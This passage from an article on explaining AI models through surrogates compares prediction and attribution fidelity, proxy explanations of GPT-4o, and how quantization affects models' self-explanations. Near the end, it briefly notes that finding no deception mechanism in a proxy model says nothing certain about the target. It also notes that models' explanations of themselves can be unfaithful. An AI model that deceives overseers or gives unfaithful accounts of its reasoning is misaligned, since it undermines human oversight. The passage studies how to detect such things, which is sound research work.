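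This matters less to someone who only wants to explain the network, because a faithful surrogate should also reproduce the network's mistakes. The size of the gap is also surprising. If both linear models were the best possible fits and all the figures came from the same data, about 85% of the network's remaining error would be a linear function of its inputs, and training should have removed that part. The exact numbers may partly reflect how the models were fitted.

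A surrogate's fidelity can also differ between groups. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth, but 0.29 in the bottom tenth. A bank that checked a surrogate only on typical applicants could overestimate how well it describes decisions about the poorest applicants.

### Prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity

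A smaller language model can read the same prompts as the target, so researchers can compare both the two models' answers and how they react to changes in the prompts. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta did this in June 2026 with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of passages with yes-or-no questions, which the models had to answer with "true" or "false".

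For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded the log-odds ℓ of "true" against "false". They then removed one sentence at a time, including sentences of the instructions and the question itself, and recorded the change:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

With S for the surrogate and T for the target, the two measures are

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

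Here r² is the squared correlation over all prompts or all removals. It is 1 if one model's values are a linear function of the other's, so a surrogate can be less confident than its target and still get a perfect score.

Across all 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.45. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall, since any pair could still have scored at least 0.91 despite that variation. When single words were removed, the median attribution fidelity was only 0.17.

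Some of the 0.45 doesn't reflect the content of the sentences, because removing the question, for example, tends to weaken any model's answer. When the researchers shuffled the effects among sentences with the same role and position, across prompts with the same correct answer and the same model answers, an r² of 0.175 remained. For sentences from the passage alone, the shuffle left 0.02, compared with an attribution fidelity of 0.40 without shuffling. The models therefore rely to some extent on the same evidence.

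The loan models show how the two measures can give different results. Suppose AND is a closed target, OR is an open surrogate, and a bank compares them on applicants who have both problems or neither. They agree on every applicant, so prediction fidelity is 1. But fixing one problem for an applicant who has both changes AND's decision but not OR's, so someone who relied on OR would wrongly tell a refused applicant that fixing one problem would not help.

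### What remains when both models are right

Chlenski and colleagues summarise their result as models giving the same answer but often for different reasons. Their further analysis suggests this summary is too simple, because models score higher on prediction fidelity just by giving the same answers.

Suppose two models each give log-odds of around +5 when the answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", with independent random variation of standard deviation 2. If both answers are equally common, the r² between their log-odds is 0.74, even though the models have only the answer in common. The shared answer does not inflate attribution fidelity, because Δℓ is the difference between two versions of the same prompt, so the common +5 or −5 cancels.

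The researchers therefore recalculated both measures on subsets of the prompts:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Both models right | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Both right, answer is "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Both right, answer is "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap nearly disappears among prompts with the same correct answer, and it reverses among those that both models got right. It remains when all the prompts that both models got right are pooled across answers, because those prompts again form two separate clusters.

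Keeping only correct answers of one kind restricts the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation, so the reversal doesn't show that models agree more about reasons than about answers. It is safer to conclude that 0.72 and 0.45 are not on a common scale and that the difference between them means little. The 0.45 is still a reason for caution, since it leaves more than half of the variation in the target's reactions unexplained.

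Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs of models with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94).

### Attention patterns agree but predict little

Researchers can also inspect the internals of an open surrogate. Chlenski and colleagues measured each open model's attention to each sentence from the position where the model gives its answer, averaged over all layers. These attention patterns were very similar across models, with a median r² of 0.90, but they explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how removing a sentence changed another model's log-odds.

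This comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage, because attention weights are never negative and can't show whether a sentence supported an answer or counted against it. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, attention explained 20% of the variation in effect size, or 12% to 14% for sentences from the passage. The agreement between models is therefore a much weaker guide to the effects than it appears.

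Another internal measurement did better. Removing a sentence changes the list of numbers h at the last layer by some amount Δh, and the effect on the log-odds is

Δℓ = Δh · (W_true − W_false) = |Δh| · |W_true − W_false| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the direction that separates the two answers. For passage sentences, the size of the change, |Δh|, in an open model explained 43% of the variation in the size of another model's effects. The open models agreed much less about cos θ, which determines whether the sentence helped or hurt the answer (a median r² of 0.14).

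### When a surrogate finds the right sentence

Users can't judge from an average over thousands of prompts whether to trust the surrogate on one of them. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a warning sign, using Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. They calculated how strongly Qwen's answer depended on any single sentence in the passage, which requires no access to GPT-4o.

For the third of prompts where this dependence was strongest, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's in 82% of cases. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o's in 63% of cases, and choosing at random in 29%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's sentence matched in only 47% of cases. The pattern held for five other target models and for a smaller Llama surrogate. By contrast, high surrogate confidence in the answer did not improve the match for any of the twelve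 surrogate-target pairs.

Most of the favourable cases were questions that Qwen answered "true". A single sentence often states that something is true, while a "false" answer may depend on what the passage doesn't mention, and removing a sentence can't reveal that.

The surrogate was also poor at explaining errors that it didn't share. On the same favourable third, when a target was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models had the same top sentence in only 40% to 49% of cases. So an applicant who thinks the bank's model made a mistake can't expect much help from a surrogate that would have decided correctly.

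### Small models as proxies for GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues report a more encouraging result: explanations of GPT-4o made with small Qwen models reach over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made with GPT-4o itself. They used LIME and Kernel SHAP, which fit a linear surrogate to a model's answers on altered copies of one prompt. Fidelity is the share of altered copies on which an explanation correctly predicts GPT-4o's answer.

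They don't use the small model everywhere. The procedure has two checks:

1. Before using a small model on a task, explain up to 50 inputs with both models, choosing only inputs on which they give the same answer. A statistical test checks whether the small model's explanations are on average at least 90% as accurate as GPT-4o's own.
2. For each new input, run both models once. If they agree, use the small model's explanation. Otherwise, explain GPT-4o directly.

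The loan models show why the first check is important. AND and OR both refuse the applicant (1, 1), so OR passes the second check as a proxy for AND. But if LIME weights the four possible versions of the file equally, it produces the linear formulas above. OR's formula predicts only two of AND's four decisions, while AND's own formula predicts all four. OR would fail the first check if most files were like this one.

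Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B both exceeded 90% for GPT-4o on six datasets covering sentiment, fake news, multiple-choice questions and short answers. The procedure saved up to about 88% of the cost of explaining GPT-4o, depending on the task and the proxy.

This doesn't contradict the median attribution fidelity of 0.45, because accuracy depends only on the answer, while attribution fidelity also counts changes in the log-odds that leave the answer the same. An explanation with no content can also have high accuracy. If 80% of the altered copies keep the original answer, always predicting "no change" is right 80% of the time. If GPT-4o's own explanations are right 88% of the time, this empty explanation has a relative fidelity of 91%.

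The studies also selected cases differently. Chlenski and colleagues included prompts on which the models disagreed, and attribution fidelity rose from 0.45 to 0.59 when they kept only prompts that both models got right. Screening probably explains part of the difference between the results, and the choice of measure probably explains much of the rest. Both results can be correct, but only attribution fidelity directly tests whether the models respond to the same evidence.

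A practical test by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They used explanations to remove unimportant examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, GPT-4o's own explanations let them remove 60.5% of the examples, and the proxy's explanations let them remove 55.4%, or 92% as many. But random deletion removed 45.9%. The proxy's explanations therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own gave, which is useful but well short of a near-perfect substitute.

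### A surrogate trained on prompts and responses

These comparisons work best when the output is a single word or a short answer. In August 2026, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, proposed a method for longer responses that needs only the target's text. It finds the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen sentence of the response:

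1. Collect prompts and the target's responses, and convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Train a network to give a low score, called the energy E, to real pairs of prompt and response and a high score to false pairs. Some false pairs contain responses by people or other models. Others combine parts of a prompt and a response that don't belong together.
3. Train a second network, the interpreter, to give each prompt sentence a weight m_i between 0 and 1 by minimising

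   E(selected sentences, chosen sentence) − E(other sentences, chosen sentence) + λ·Σ m_i

The first two terms favour a selection that fits the response and omits nothing relevant. The last term penalises selecting more sentences, much as the complexity penalty keeps a surrogate simple. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the target, and explanations after that require none. LIME needs 1,000 queries for each long prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries in total once there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

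To test it, Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write biographies from lists of facts. They then reran each model with only the selected facts, and again with only the others. A separate model scored, from 0 to 1, how far each new text still implied the chosen sentence. The table shows the score with the selected facts minus the score with the others, so higher is better.

| Method | Llama | Gemma |
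|---|---|---|
| The new method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| LIME, adapted to use only text | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Matching words between facts and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues say their method beats the targets' explanations of themselves, but on this measure it does so only for Llama. The measure also isn't adjusted for the number of facts selected, the flaw Huang and Chan identified in earlier deletion tests, so a method that selected every fact would probably score very well. Random selection probably scores so badly partly because it selects few facts.

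A more basic limitation is that the first network learns which sentences tend to occur together, not what happens if one is missing. If nearly all applicants in the training data have both problems or neither, the data give little basis for telling which problem led to a refusal. An optional step lowers this risk by querying the target with reduced prompts during training.

### What quantization does to explanations

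The owner of a large model can make a surrogate by compressing it. Quantization, unlike pruning, keeps every part of the model but stores its weights less precisely. Models usually use 16 or 32 bits per weight, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. Each error is small, but a model has billions of weights, so the combined errors may change borderline answers.

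In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (January 2026), Wang, Feldhus and colleagues studied how quantization affects models' explanations of their own answers. They applied three common quantization methods to six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPTQ rounds the weights in a way that limits the resulting error, AWQ protects weights that handle unusually large activations, and the bitsandbytes software converts weights to 4-bit or 8-bit formats. The models explained their answers in ordinary language and also produced counterfactuals.

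The average losses from quantization were modest, at up to 4.4% for the quality of explanations and 3.9% for their faithfulness. Larger models' explanations lost less faithfulness. No quantization method was consistently best, and in some cases the quantized model did better than the original.

These averages conceal some very large changes. Wang and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness for the written explanations. The first, the bias test, is a version of Turpin and colleagues' hint test. The second, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, with 1 for perfect agreement. These are three results from a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another:

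| Model and method | Bias test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | 90.0% to 41.8% | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B, 4-bit bitsandbytes | 87.0% to 83.4% | 0.74 to 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit GPTQ | 95.6% to 96.4% | 0.88 to 0.88 |

The first two models each failed badly on one test and did reasonably well on the other, so a developer who ran only one test could miss the problem. Wang and colleagues recommend checking explanations for each intended use, which seems right because the large drops are so unpredictable.

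They also asked 48 people to rate explanations from three of the Qwen models. People rated the explanations up to 8.5% lower on trustworthiness and coherence after quantization. Language models that rated the same explanations did not reproduce this pattern, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with people's. Trustworthiness and coherence ratings measure plausibility, so they can't establish whether the explanations had become less faithful.

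The study tests whether a quantized copy's explanations match the copy's behaviour, but someone who wants to use the copy as a surrogate most needs to know whether they match the original model's behaviour. For example, Llama 3 8B's counterfactuals for news articles changed its own answer in 49% of cases before 4-bit GPTQ quantization and in 65% afterwards. The copy's counterfactuals were more often valid for the copy, but some of them may not change the original model's answer. A user can easily check this by running them through the original, and can also measure attribution fidelity between the two versions.

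### Equal outputs and different mechanisms

A surrogate that gives the same outputs as its target may still compute them differently. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and discuss it mainly for proxies built from a model's own activations, such as sparse autoencoders. The problem is at least as serious when the surrogate is a separate language model that never had access to the target's internal numbers.

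Suppose two loan models both follow the AND rule. One counts the applicant's problems and refuses if there are two. The other checks the payment record first and looks at income only if there are missed payments. They make the same decision on all four files and react the same way to every change, so both kinds of fidelity are perfect. But only the first model contains a count of problems. If it were the surrogate and the second model were the target, a researcher who found the count in the surrogate and concluded that the target had one too would be wrong.

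The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. If researchers find no part of a surrogate that responds to gender, the target may still have one, especially if it affects only rare cases that their tests didn't include. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that finding no mechanism for deception in a proxy justifies only a statement about the proxy.

They suggest testing surrogates with interchange interventions. An investigator runs the surrogate on two files, copies an internal value from one run into the other and records the new decision. The investigator then does the same with the part of the target thought to match. If the two models' decisions agree over many swaps, this is evidence of a shared mechanism. The test requires access to the inside of the target, so outsiders who use a surrogate because they lack that access cannot run it.
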